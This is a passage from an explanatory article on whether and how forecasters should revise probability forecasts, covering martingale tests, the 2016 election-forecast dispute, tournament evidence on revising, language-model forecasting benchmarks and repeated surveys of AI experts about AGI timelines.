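That is slightly above 0.21, but it doesn't show that the forecaster overreacted, because only the average has to be 0.21. For example, a forecaster who stays at 30% until the answer comes out has a total of 0.7² = 0.49 if the event happens and 0.3² = 0.09 if it doesn't. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

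A single series of forecasts is strong evidence against a forecaster only if its movement is very large. One of Augenblick and Rabin's general bounds implies that if a rational forecast starts at 30%, its total movement will exceed about 2.5 at most 5% of the time. A forecast would reach that total by swinging 40 points about sixteen times. The bound is cautious because it must hold for every possible pattern of evidence. For forecasts that start at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin believe the true 5% cutoff is about 1.3.

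A total can't show that a forecaster moved too little, however low it is. In the deadline example, the forecast starts at 41%, so the expected total is 0.24. If the milestone doesn't arrive, which is the most likely result, the five small falls give a total of only 0.03, about a seventh of the expected total.

The comparison becomes useful with many series, because luck averages out. Augenblick and Rabin found about 20% too much movement in the forecasts of people in a large forecasting tournament. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair were close to the rule after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

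The direction of the error narrows down its cause but doesn't identify it. Too much movement can come from overreacting to new evidence or forgetting old evidence. Too little can come from underreacting to new evidence or reading it as support for what one already believes. The comparison also can't detect an error in a move that starts from exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is zero there.

### Do past revisions predict later ones?

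Economists had worked on this problem decades earlier, using forecasts of quantities such as economic growth. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether one revision in a series of forecasts for the same event helped to predict the next. One revision shouldn't help to predict the next if the forecaster uses all the information in earlier forecasts. If it does, the forecaster could have made part of the later revision sooner.

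Suppose bad news should lower a growth forecast by two percentage points, but the forecaster closes only half of the remaining gap each quarter. The revisions are −1, −0.5, −0.25 and so on, so anyone who has seen the first can predict the second. A forecaster who took in the news at once would revise once, by −2, and the next revision would depend on later news, which is as likely to be good as bad.

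Nordhaus ran 51 such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and in 50 of them successive revisions tended to go in the same direction. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had earlier examined about 1,200 adjustments by major forecasters between 1978 and 1982. They concluded that the forecasters took in news slowly, in a pattern consistent with a dislike of large, sudden changes. A forecaster who halves a growth forecast overnight has to explain what was wrong with the old one, so spreading the revision over a year is more comfortable.

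Later researchers judged economic forecasters more favorably. *The track record of survey-based macroeconomic forecasting*, a literature review, reports that by the 1990s the prevailing view was that consensus forecasts had very little bias, though economists still disagreed about individual forecasters.

A group forecast can look slow to update even when its members aren't. If news justifies moving from 40% to 60%, and half of a crowd makes the whole move this month and the other half next month, the crowd's mean goes from 40% to 50% to 60%. The second revision is then predictable from the first. Some of this is bound to happen on Metaculus, where a forecast stands until its owner changes it. A reader could correctly predict the crowd's next move without knowing anything that the individual forecasters had missed.

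The deadline example, in which the forecast falls year after year, is consistent with Nordhaus's test as long as the sample includes cases in which the event happened. Across many such questions, a few large upward jumps cancel out the many small falls, and one revision doesn't predict the next. If a researcher studied only questions on which nothing had happened yet, every forecaster would seem to be making the same downward correction repeatedly.

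### The dispute over the 2016 election forecasts

The best-known attempt to apply these ideas to a public dashboard concerned the 2016 US presidential election forecast from FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's site. Its chance of a Hillary Clinton win rose and fell repeatedly during the campaign. Madeka (2017), in *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes*, read the chart as showing 90% in August and 55% in October. He argued that a forecaster who believed the probability could move that much should have said 50%.

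Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an author and former fund manager, turned the complaint into a theory in *Election Predictions as Martingales* (2017), which treats a forecast as the price of a ticket that pays out if the candidate wins. He argued that if much could still change before the election, the price should be close to 50% and fairly steady. If a forecaster's price swung widely, a trader could profit by buying tickets from the forecaster when the price was low and selling them back when it was high, which is known as arbitrage.

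The mathematician Aubrey Clayton replied that the first half of this is right and the second half is wrong. Clayton (2019), in *Election predictions are arbitrage-free*, used a simple model in which a candidate's lead takes a random step each day. The chance of winning then depends on

lead / (daily step size × √days left).

Doubling the size of the daily steps doubles the uncertainty about the days left, which pulls the forecast towards 50%. But it also typically doubles the lead, which pushes the forecast away from 50%, and the two effects cancel. In an even race, the forecast at the halfway point is equally likely to be any probability from 0% to 100%, whatever the step size, so a perfectly rational forecast will be below 25% or above 75% at that point half the time. Clayton put FiveThirtyEight's range over the last five months at 55% to 85%, which isn't remarkable by that standard.

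Small changes in the polls can produce such swings. In an example from Gelman and colleagues, a candidate who needs 51.7% of the vote is forecast to get 54%, give or take 2 points, and so has an 87.5% chance of winning. If the forecast share drops by half a point, a smaller change than any pollster can measure, the chance falls to 81.6%.

In their answer to Clayton, Taleb and Madeka (2019), in *All roads lead to quantitative finance*, pointed out that Taleb's paper never mentioned FiveThirtyEight. Their objection to the site, they wrote, was to abrupt changes over much shorter periods than five months. They also described the trade more exactly. The trader sells in proportion to how far the forecast has risen above its starting value, and buys in proportion to how far it has fallen below. In discrete steps, the profit comes to

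(sum of squared moves) − (final value − starting value)².

This is close to Augenblick and Rabin's rule. For a rational forecaster who starts at p, the second term averages p(1 − p), so the trader breaks even on average. The trader would have lost 0.26 against the forecast that ran 30%, 50%, 40%, 70%, 100%, because the squared moves add up to 0.23 and the second term is 0.49. With a 30% start, the second term can't exceed 0.49, so the trader is certain to profit only if the squared moves add up to more than 0.49.

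A rough calculation suggests that the 2016 swings were not extreme. Three full swings between 55% and 85% add 0.27 to the total. Madeka gives Silver's forecast for Clinton as 70%, and the drop to zero when she lost adds 0.49. The total is 0.76, leaving out the smaller daily moves. That is three times the 0.25 that a forecaster starting near 50% should expect, but well below the cutoff of about 1.3, and most of it comes from Clinton's loss.

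Both sides continued the argument in the comments on Andrew Gelman's blog post *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts and some other issues* (2020). Clayton wrote that no one could tell whether FiveThirtyEight's forecasts were too volatile or not volatile enough. Madeka thought people could check the published series afterwards. Another commenter objected that whether a series is a martingale depends on what the forecaster knew and assumed, which outsiders can't tell from the chart. Clayton seems to have the better case on the size of the swings, though this doesn't show that the forecasts were good.

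Examining the forecasting method turned out to be more informative than examining the plotted forecast. Gelman and colleagues judged that neither FiveThirtyEight's 2020 forecast nor The Economist's, which Gelman had helped to build, could be expected to have the martingale property, and they called this a flaw. The Economist's model used current economic conditions without allowing for how they might change by November. They thought the model would have been less confident of a Biden win early in the campaign if it had included that uncertainty. In Nautilus, Clayton suggested that Taleb could have made a similar criticism of FiveThirtyEight, that a forecaster who has seen only calm polls may underestimate the chance of a shock.

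### AI dates that have not resolved

A series of forecast dates for AI milestones is harder to test than a series of election probabilities. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, which gives the squared moves a fixed scale, but dates have no such limits. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could come from a rational forecaster if sufficiently extreme outcomes are possible. Judging whether a twelve-year move is too large therefore requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was to begin with.

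*Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) offers a way around this for forecasters who publish a whole distribution. The reader picks a fixed threshold and tracks the probability that the forecast puts below it. Cotra's 2020 model had a median of 2052, so it gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by that year. Linear interpolation between the dates Cotra published in 2022 puts the chance by 2052 at about 63%. The squared move is 0.13², or about 0.02, while the expected total of squared moves for a forecast that starts at 50% is 0.25. By this measure, the revision was fairly small, although it sounded dramatic. This doesn't show whether Cotra overreacted, because the square of a single move from 50% can never exceed 0.25. The comparison is also only approximate, because Cotra used a lower bar for transformative AI in 2022.

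A newer method applies to whole distributions. In *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) present what they describe as the first test of calibration for repeated probability forecasts of the same event. They show that such a series is calibrated if it has the martingale property and its last forecast is calibrated. In principle, researchers could check the first condition for forecasts of AI dates now, but they will need outcomes to check the second.

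The shortage of independent cases is a bigger obstacle. Hundreds of people have published AGI dates, but they are all forecasting much the same event and reacting to the same models. When many of them moved their dates earlier in response to OpenAI's reasoning models, their changes were closer to one observation than to hundreds. Every series of AGI forecasts so far also comes from a world in which AGI has not arrived, and this one-sided sample makes honest deadline forecasts look slow to update.

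Apart from the effect of newcomers, the shift in Metaculus's median forecast from 2070 to 2031 has at least two possible explanations. The crowd may have been slow to accept what it already had reason to believe, or AI progress may have surprised it several times in a row. If slow updating were the only cause, we would expect the median to keep moving in the same direction, so its reversal in 2025 is weak evidence against that explanation. The AI Futures Project has also moved its dates both earlier and later. But a forecaster can reverse direction because of noise as well as good judgment.

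Passing all these tests would not show that a forecaster's date is right. A forecaster who ignores a whole category of evidence, such as limits on the supply of chips, can still pass by updating correctly on everything else. The tests are more useful for AI questions that resolve within a year, because researchers can collect many series of estimates and compare them with outcomes.

For the distant dates, readers can at least ask forecasters to say in advance how they would respond to news. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to an AI milestone by 2030. They see a 50% chance that METR's time horizon will pass a month by the end of 2027, and they would go to 60% if it does. To be consistent, they must drop to 20% if it doesn't. If they would drop only to 35%, their forecast today should be 47.5%.

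## Does revising a forecast make it more accurate?

People who say that revising improves a forecast could mean one of three things. They might mean that later forecasts are more accurate than earlier ones because more information is available, which researchers can test by scoring the same forecasters on the same questions at two dates. They might mean that people who revise often are better forecasters, which researchers can test by comparing how often people revise with how accurate they are. Or they might mean that revising itself makes forecasts more accurate, so that forecasters would score better if prompted to revise more. Showing this requires an experiment that randomly assigns who revises, because otherwise the keenest and best-informed people will do most of the revising.

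Evidence that later forecasts are more accurate is easy to find. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares language models with Manifold's prices on 208 questions. Its figures imply that the market's Brier score (lower is better) was about a quarter lower when the questions closed than in August 2025. The traders could have improved their score without becoming more skilful, because the answers to many questions are nearly public by the last day.

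Not every revision helps, however. If a forecaster reports a probability q when the evidence supports p, the expected Brier score is

2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)².

The first term shrinks as evidence pushes p towards 0% or 100%. The second grows as the forecast moves away from what the evidence supports. Suppose a forecaster at 50% gets news that justifies a move to either 30% or 70%. Making that move improves the expected score from 0.50 to 0.42, since lower is better. If the forecaster instead moves to 70% because of a vivid headline that has no bearing on the question, the expected score worsens to 0.58. Real revisions mix information and noise, so only data can settle whether they improve people's scores.

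### Habits and accuracy in a four-year tournament

Most of what researchers know about revising forecasts comes from a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited volunteers to forecast world events, won the tournament. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 of these volunteers and 481 geopolitical questions, which stayed open for a median of 81 days. The volunteers worked alone, without seeing anyone else's estimates, and could revise whenever they liked.

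Atanasov and colleagues recorded how often people revised their forecasts, how far they moved, and how often they re-entered the number they already had. For example, someone who enters 25%, enters 25% again, then moves to 45% and finally to 9% has made three forecasts and one confirmation, with an average step of 28 points. The average volunteer made two forecasts per question, and so one revision, with a step of 20 points.

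The researchers split each person's questions at random, measured habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this 50 times. They used separate questions because a surprising event can cause both a large revision and a bad score on the same question. The table shows the Brier scores that their statistical model predicts for an untrained forecaster who is average in everything except one habit. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

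| Habit | Low | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 (score 0.39) | 1.7 (score 0.36) | 2.8 (score 0.33) |
| Average step | 10 points (score 0.33) | 20 points (score 0.36) | 31 points (score 0.39) |
| Share of entries that repeat the last one | 1% (score 0.35) | 19% (score 0.36) | 37% (score 0.37) |

The average number of forecasts is 1.7 here, and not two, because the model works with logarithms.

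People who revised both more often than the median and in smaller steps had an average score of 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who revised rarely and in large steps (lower is better). The frequent, small-step group was better calibrated, but that explains only about 0.02 of the 0.14 gap. The rest came from discrimination, meaning that they gave clearly higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't.

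People who revise often are better forecasters, at least on questions like these. Atanasov and colleagues scored each person's first and last forecasts separately. Frequent revisers had no advantage in their first forecasts, but by the last forecast, people who revised one standard deviation more often scored 0.18 standard deviations better. This would happen if revising improves accuracy, but also if some people simply follow the news more closely, because they would revise more along the way and know more by the end. The frequent revisers did log in more often and click on more news links, and they knew more about politics before they started.

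Step size showed the reverse pattern. Forecasters whose steps were one standard deviation smaller made first forecasts that were 0.12 standard deviations better, but their advantage had shrunk to 0.04 by the last forecast. Small steps were mainly a sign that a forecaster had started close to the right number and so had little reason to make large revisions. Someone who starts at 80% on something that deserves 20% will eventually need to make a large one.

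"Move in small steps" is therefore poor advice, as a simulation in the same study confirms. It stretched or shrank each forecaster's revisions by up to 30%, then rescored each final forecast. With a 30% stretch, the run of 25%, 45% and 9% becomes 25%, 51% and 4%. Shrinking the revisions worsened scores by up to 4%, while stretching them by 20–30% improved scores by only 0.3% on average. About 65% of the forecasters would have gained from larger revisions and 25% from smaller ones.

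On average, people underreacted slightly, and correcting this would hardly have mattered. By comparison, people who naturally took small steps had last-forecast scores about 30% lower than those who took large ones. The simulation varied only the size of revisions that people had chosen to make, so it can't show what would have happened if they had made more revisions or none.

However, the same forecasts moved too much according to the Augenblick–Rabin rule. Both results can be true if people revise their forecasts up and down repeatedly but still stop a little short of the estimate the evidence supports.

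More frequent revision may also stop helping at some point. Atanasov and colleagues separately analyzed 175 superforecasters, the top 2% of each season's entrants, who made about five forecasts per question in steps of 11 points. Among them, how often they revised was not a statistically significant predictor of accuracy. Someone who already checks a question every week probably gains little by checking it every day.

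### An hour of training

The tournament did include an experiment. At the start of each season, the project randomly assigned about half of its new forecasters to a training course that took roughly an hour. The course taught them to look for comparison classes and base rates (how often similar things have happened before), combine conflicting sources, and update when news came in. It improved accuracy by about 8–10% in each of the four seasons.

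Training also made forecasters' revisions 12% smaller. Trained forecasters made about 15% more forecasts per question, though that difference could be chance. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect occurs through an intermediate change, smaller revisions accounted for an estimated 29% of the gain in accuracy (95% interval 9% to 55%). More frequent revising accounted for an estimated 17%, but its interval includes zero.

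Random assignment shows that the course improved accuracy, but not that smaller steps or extra revisions did, because those were not assigned at random. The course changed many things at once, and the lesson on base rates alone could produce the whole pattern. People who start from a base rate make better first forecasts, so they score better and also take smaller steps because they have less to correct. In a mediation analysis, the smaller steps would appear to explain some of the gain even if they had no effect. Atanasov and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, and point out that the course included no instruction to take small steps.

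A direct test would be easy to run. A forecasting platform could randomly select half of its forecaster-question pairs, remind those forecasters to revisit those questions, and compare the accuracy of the two halves' forecasts as of a fixed date a few weeks later. Any difference would come from the reminder and the revisions it prompted.

### The value of a second look

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, ran a public forecasting challenge from February to September 2021 with the psychologist Adam Grant, whose book *Think Again* is about changing one's mind. The challenge had 25 questions and attracted 2,274 forecasters. Karvetski (2022), in *Forecasters Who Think Again Are More Accurate*, reports that people who forecast a question once averaged a Brier score of 0.46 on it, while people who revised once averaged 0.33. Good Judgment had an interest in this result, because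 it sells forecasts and had sent entrants weekly tips that included updating often, but Karvetski does try to rule out the obvious objections.

To keep revisers from benefiting from later information, Karvetski compared first forecasts with revised ones that other people made on the same question on the same day. The revised forecasts still did better, with 0.278 against 0.362. The gap was wider, at 0.220 against 0.367, among people who had joined the site around the start of the challenge or later, which suggests that the revisers' advantage wasn't just due to experience. The forecasters may still have differed in other ways, because a newcomer who comes back to a question may well be more conscientious than one who doesn't.

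In 1,921 cases, the same person forecast a question and then revised the forecast within 30 days. Accuracy improved most when they revised on the same day, with almost no time for news to arrive. The gain was smaller after longer gaps and began to grow again only after about ten days. Judging by their comments, some same-day revisers had misread the question or entered the wrong number. Others had read other people's reasoning after posting their own, or had done more research.

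Part of the benefit of revising comes from catching mistakes, not from new evidence. But the forecasters who revised chose to look again, often because they had spotted a problem, so the gain would presumably be smaller for someone told to revise at random.

Karvetski also found that the spread between different people's forecasts on the same question and day was 31% smaller for revised forecasts than for first ones. Statisticians call such scatter noise, and Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, built a model to separate it from other sources of error. In their BIN model, bias is a lean in one direction across all questions, such as adding ten points to every forecast. Information is the part of a person's forecasts that varies with what later happens, and noise is the part that varies for unrelated reasons, such as mood or which article the person read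 last. An ordinary breakdown into calibration and discrimination can't separate information from noise, because someone can discriminate badly either by knowing little or by knowing a lot and reporting it erratically.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project's data and found that lower noise consistently contributed to the accuracy gains from all the methods that had worked there, which were training, teamwork, and selecting the best performers. This fits with trained forecasters making smaller revisions. It also suggests that revising can help by reducing noise in a judgment as well as by adding new information, though the estimated contribution of each depends on the model's assumptions about how people form probabilities. Copying may also explain some of the smaller spread in the 2021 challenge, because entrants could see one another's forecasts.

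### From three months to several years

The tournament's questions typically closed within a few months, and forecasters could see their scores and rankings all season, so anyone who kept overreacting to headlines would find out. People forecasting when AGI will arrive have had no such feedback, and may not get any for years.

Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they look. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters distinguished what would happen from what wouldn't as well at 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did at 60, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That is a large advantage on questions that close within a year, but nobody knows whether the same people would keep it on ten-year forecasts. The only study of 25-year forecasts that Astral Codex Ten mentions covers only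 humans.

Nobody seems to have published data on how the accuracy of AI forecasts varies with lead time, even for short lead times. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), recommends starting regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and systematically tracking who gets them right. It treats using track records to weight long-range forecasts as an open problem.

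Researchers could start by taking Metaculus's resolved AI questions and scoring the crowd forecast at several points while each question was open. They would need to use the same questions at every point, since a question that stays open for two years is usually harder than one that closes in a month. They would also need to measure time from the opening date or the scheduled deadline. Many AI questions resolve as soon as an event happens, so counting back from the resolution date would use information that no forecaster had.

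Without such a study, revising habits might be used as a substitute for a track record. Atanasov and colleagues propose this for questions that take a long time to resolve, such as those about disruptive technologies. These habits are quick to measure and very stable. How often a person revised on one half of the questions correlated at 0.98 with how often they revised on the other half.

For AI dates, though, we can't safely infer skill from frequent small revisions. A forecaster might move little because the first estimate was good or because they are ignoring evidence, and the outcome soon shows which on a short question but not on an AGI question. Cotra's 13-point move in 2022 was smaller than the tournament's average step, but its size doesn't show whether it should have been five points or thirty.

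The kind of evidence may also differ. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to fields where news comes in large, decisive pieces, such as clinical drug trials. AI is somewhat like this, because a single model release can overturn expectations within a day. Starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly has also worked less well for AI than elsewhere, and Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that reasoning from big ideas such as scaling laws works better there. If so, the habits that distinguished the best geopolitical forecasters could be typical of people whose AI forecasts lag behind events. But the AI misses may amount to one large correlated error, as some of the experts quoted by Astral Codex Ten believe, in which case those habits would still be good ones.

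### Can machines do the revising?

A forecaster tracking hundreds of questions will let most of the forecasts become outdated, so automating the updates is attractive. Early results from language models were poor. *Assessing Large Language Models in Updating Their Forecasts with New Information* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) describes EvolveCast, a test built from 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news item. Each model forecast the question with and without the news, and the researchers compared the change in its forecast with the change in the crowd's.

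The best model matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) 35% of the time, when random guessing would have matched 33%. The models often changed their forecasts too little, and the larger models did worse when given the whole sequence of news items. When the researchers asked only which way the forecast should go, the best score rose to 49%, so the models' difficulty was partly in choosing a number. These were small open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the results are best read as a record of what such models could do at the time. The test also measured agreement with the crowd, which can itself be slow or wrong.

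Later work found the opposite fault, with language models overreacting to new evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests models on scientific hypotheses with up to 16 pieces of evidence. On its scale, 1 means updates are the right size and anything lower means overreaction. Every model scored below 1, from 0.13 to 0.89. The model with the best Brier score scored only 0.41 on this scale, so a model can be accurate overall while reacting far too strongly to each new result.

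Comparing models by how much they revise their forecasts is unreliable because a model that starts out badly wrong has more room to move. The same problem affects comparisons of the tournament volunteers. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) reports that updating predicts final accuracy much better once researchers account for the initial forecast. It also reports that models seem to update more skilfully when the people who assembled the evidence already knew the outcome.

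In contests against people, AI systems have caught up quickly. Metaculus runs a series called FutureEval, which pits bots against a team of ten professional forecasters. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains the scoring. On a yes/no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. Zero means a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published the latest figures on 1 December. The last column of the table converts each score back into a ratio.

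| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability as a share of the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | almost 100% |

If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Adding more bots didn't help; a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

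None of this tests whether revising a forecast makes it more accurate. In the spring season, each question was open to bots for an hour and a half, and Metaculus scored the forecast in place when the question closed. The professionals had three days and could read one another's comments. Metaculus (2026) says that its normal FutureEval tournaments do not require updating, and directs bot makers who want updating to a smaller contest called Market Pulse.

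The Metaculus Cup, which is mainly for humans, probably comes closer to testing whether revision helps, because Metaculus averages scores over time. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots placed 33rd against 1,130 humans, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The Hindustan Times reported that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in September. The ranking doesn't separate the effect of better first forecasts from the effect of updating them.

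The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, has produced a more contested result. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. The institute planned a new round for the autumn.

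A bot that copies a market price each morning will look like a diligent reviser. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than that price, and that none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI system anchored to the market will move whenever the market does. It cites a case where superforecasters barely reacted to prominent news because the US Federal Reserve had given no signal, and they turned out to be right. One example from a company that sells superforecasts isn't much evidence, but the objection is reasonable.

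### Running the same forecaster twice

With software, researchers can run the experiment that is missing for people. They can put the same question to the same model twice, once with its earlier forecast and once without. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, wrote 330 questions from news reports about events between January and March 2026, then replayed the news to AI agents one day at a time. The agents had to come up with the possible answers themselves, so low percentages are normal. The results for GPT-5.5, the best of the agents, were:

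| What the agent had | Share of questions right |
|---|---|
| No new articles after the start | 17.9% |
| New articles every day, with the chance to revise | 24.8% |
| All articles up to the day before the answer, and no earlier forecast | 31.2% |

New information clearly made the agent's forecasts more accurate. But the agent improved only about half as much when it revised its forecasts as it went along as when it started over. Some of the difference may be due to attention, because in the last version the researchers asked the agent each question separately.

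To isolate the effect of a bad start, Goel and colleagues also gave all the agents the weakest agent's opening forecasts and let them revise from there. At the end of the three months, every agent still scored worse than it would have by making no forecast, although the agents could see from resolved questions that they were doing badly. These were spring 2026 models, and newer ones may recover better.

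An agent can still benefit from keeping notes between forecasts. Goel and colleagues tested three agents without a written memory, and all three did worse. When a search turned up only weak or outdated articles, an agent with notes often kept its earlier estimate, which it might otherwise have changed without good reason. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) found a similar benefit in *ForecastGym*. They saved search results for 150 prediction-market questions every two days in September 2026 and replayed them to several models. Notes from earlier rounds mainly made the forecasts steadier, and using them scored about as well as rereading all the evidence, with half the text to process.

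All the models still trailed the market. Where the gap was largest, missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of it as misreading did. Changing the search service altered a model's Brier score by up to 0.086 on the 0-to-2 scale, more than the difference between the models.

Sometimes the information a forecaster is missing is in the question itself. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent that had to forecast whether a price would reach $188 in a given week. The agent found a daily high of $189.33 and raised its forecast to 98%. It then found that only prices after the market's creation counted, and lowered its forecast to 45% over several steps. Like the people who revised on the same day in Good Judgment's challenge, it gained more from rereading the rules than from news.

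These results suggest that anyone running an automated dashboard should keep two forecasts for each question, one that the agent revises from its notes and one that it makes from scratch about once a month. When the two diverge, a person should review the question.

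## What happens when AI experts are asked the same question again?

AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers several times when they expect machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. The median date was about 2061 in the 2016 survey and about 2060 in the 2022 survey of 738 researchers. In the 2023 survey, the first after the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

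AI Impacts draws a new sample of people for each survey, a design called a repeated cross-section. In 2023, 2,778 researchers responded, nearly four times as many as the year before, and AI Impacts invited authors from more conferences. Most researchers may have changed their minds after seeing ChatGPT, or a minority may have changed theirs a lot. Some of the shift could also be a composition effect, if people who expected advanced AI soon had become more willing to respond. Separating these explanations would require asking the same people twice.

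Wording changes the answers even more than the year of the survey does. AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Respondents may picture a laboratory demonstration when they read "task" and a real workplace when they read "occupation". Some respondents give the year by which the chance reaches 50%, while others give the chance by a fixed year, and the second form of the question tends to produce later dates.

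Anyone quoting these surveys can therefore choose a number to suit their argument. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a median of 2116 for automating all jobs as a sign that experts are far more cautious about AGI than the heads of AI companies. Someone arguing the opposite could quote 2047, apparently from the same survey. The surveys are better evidence of which way estimates are moving, because the date for automating all jobs also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116.

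### A panel with the same members

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same group of experts, the LEAP panel, in roughly monthly rounds called waves. It launched the panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. The panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Just over half of the computer scientists were professors, and 20 of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

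Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions for comparison. The institute weights the public's answers to match the national population. Many of the public participants had been especially engaged in earlier studies, so weighting may not make them typical.

Not everyone answers every time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives totals of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Changes in the mix of professions probably don't affect the expert median much. In the first three waves, the institute compared each pair of professions on every question about the pace of AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Experts disagree far more within professions than between them. The most optimistic quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to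 make up at least half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter expected 10% or less.

For most questions, the institute reports the median expert's forecast. When a question asks for a number or a date, panelists give several points on a distribution, and the institute takes the median at each point. Taking medians this way can hide disagreement. Suppose a third of the panel is sure that an event will happen in the 2030s, a third in the 2050s and a third in the 2090s. The median of their early estimates and the median of their late ones will both fall in the 2050s, so the panel will look confident about a decade that two-thirds of its members have ruled out. Pooling the distributions, which means averaging the probabilities panelists give each date, would show the full spread. The project's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), has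 an appendix on estimating pooled distributions.

### The scenario question and its correction

In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the slow one, it is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

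Within days of the report's release in November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard criticized it in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Panelists had to choose among the three scenarios, so someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described would still have picked it. The percentages therefore showed which scenario panelists thought would be the closest match, and the report omitted that qualification.

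Bouchard later raised a more serious objection. The institute had asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030, and a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be moderate, with a few striking advances, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. That expert answers 23% but sees no chance of progress that most people would call rapid. A second expert sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and otherwise expects no votes for that scenario. The second expert's average expected share is also 23%, so both give the same answer despite holding different views.

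A member of the institute's team replied that the panelists were sophisticated enough to understand a best-match question, and that the question was never meant to cover extreme outcomes. But the institute accepted the criticism of its wording. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate but much less useful to someone who wants to know how likely rapid progress is.

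The institute still uses the scenarios, now mostly as conditions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, on Wave 9, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on Wave 10, panelists say what they would expect if progress up to 2030 were slow and if it were rapid. These are some of the median expert's answers:

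| Question | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

To get the panel's overall estimate of the risk of catastrophe, a reader would have to weight the conditional estimates by the probability of each scenario, and the vote shares from the first wave cannot be used as those probabilities. The conditional estimates also record how much the panelists think their estimates should change once they learn how fast AI has progressed. If the institute asks about the same risks in 2030, it can check whether they changed that much.

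### The first repeated question

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute for the first time repeated a question from Wave 1. It asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that Nate Silver devised and named after the Richter scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists spread their probability over the levels, and the institute calculated each person's expected level.

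The same 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, so the changes in their averages can't be a composition effect.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
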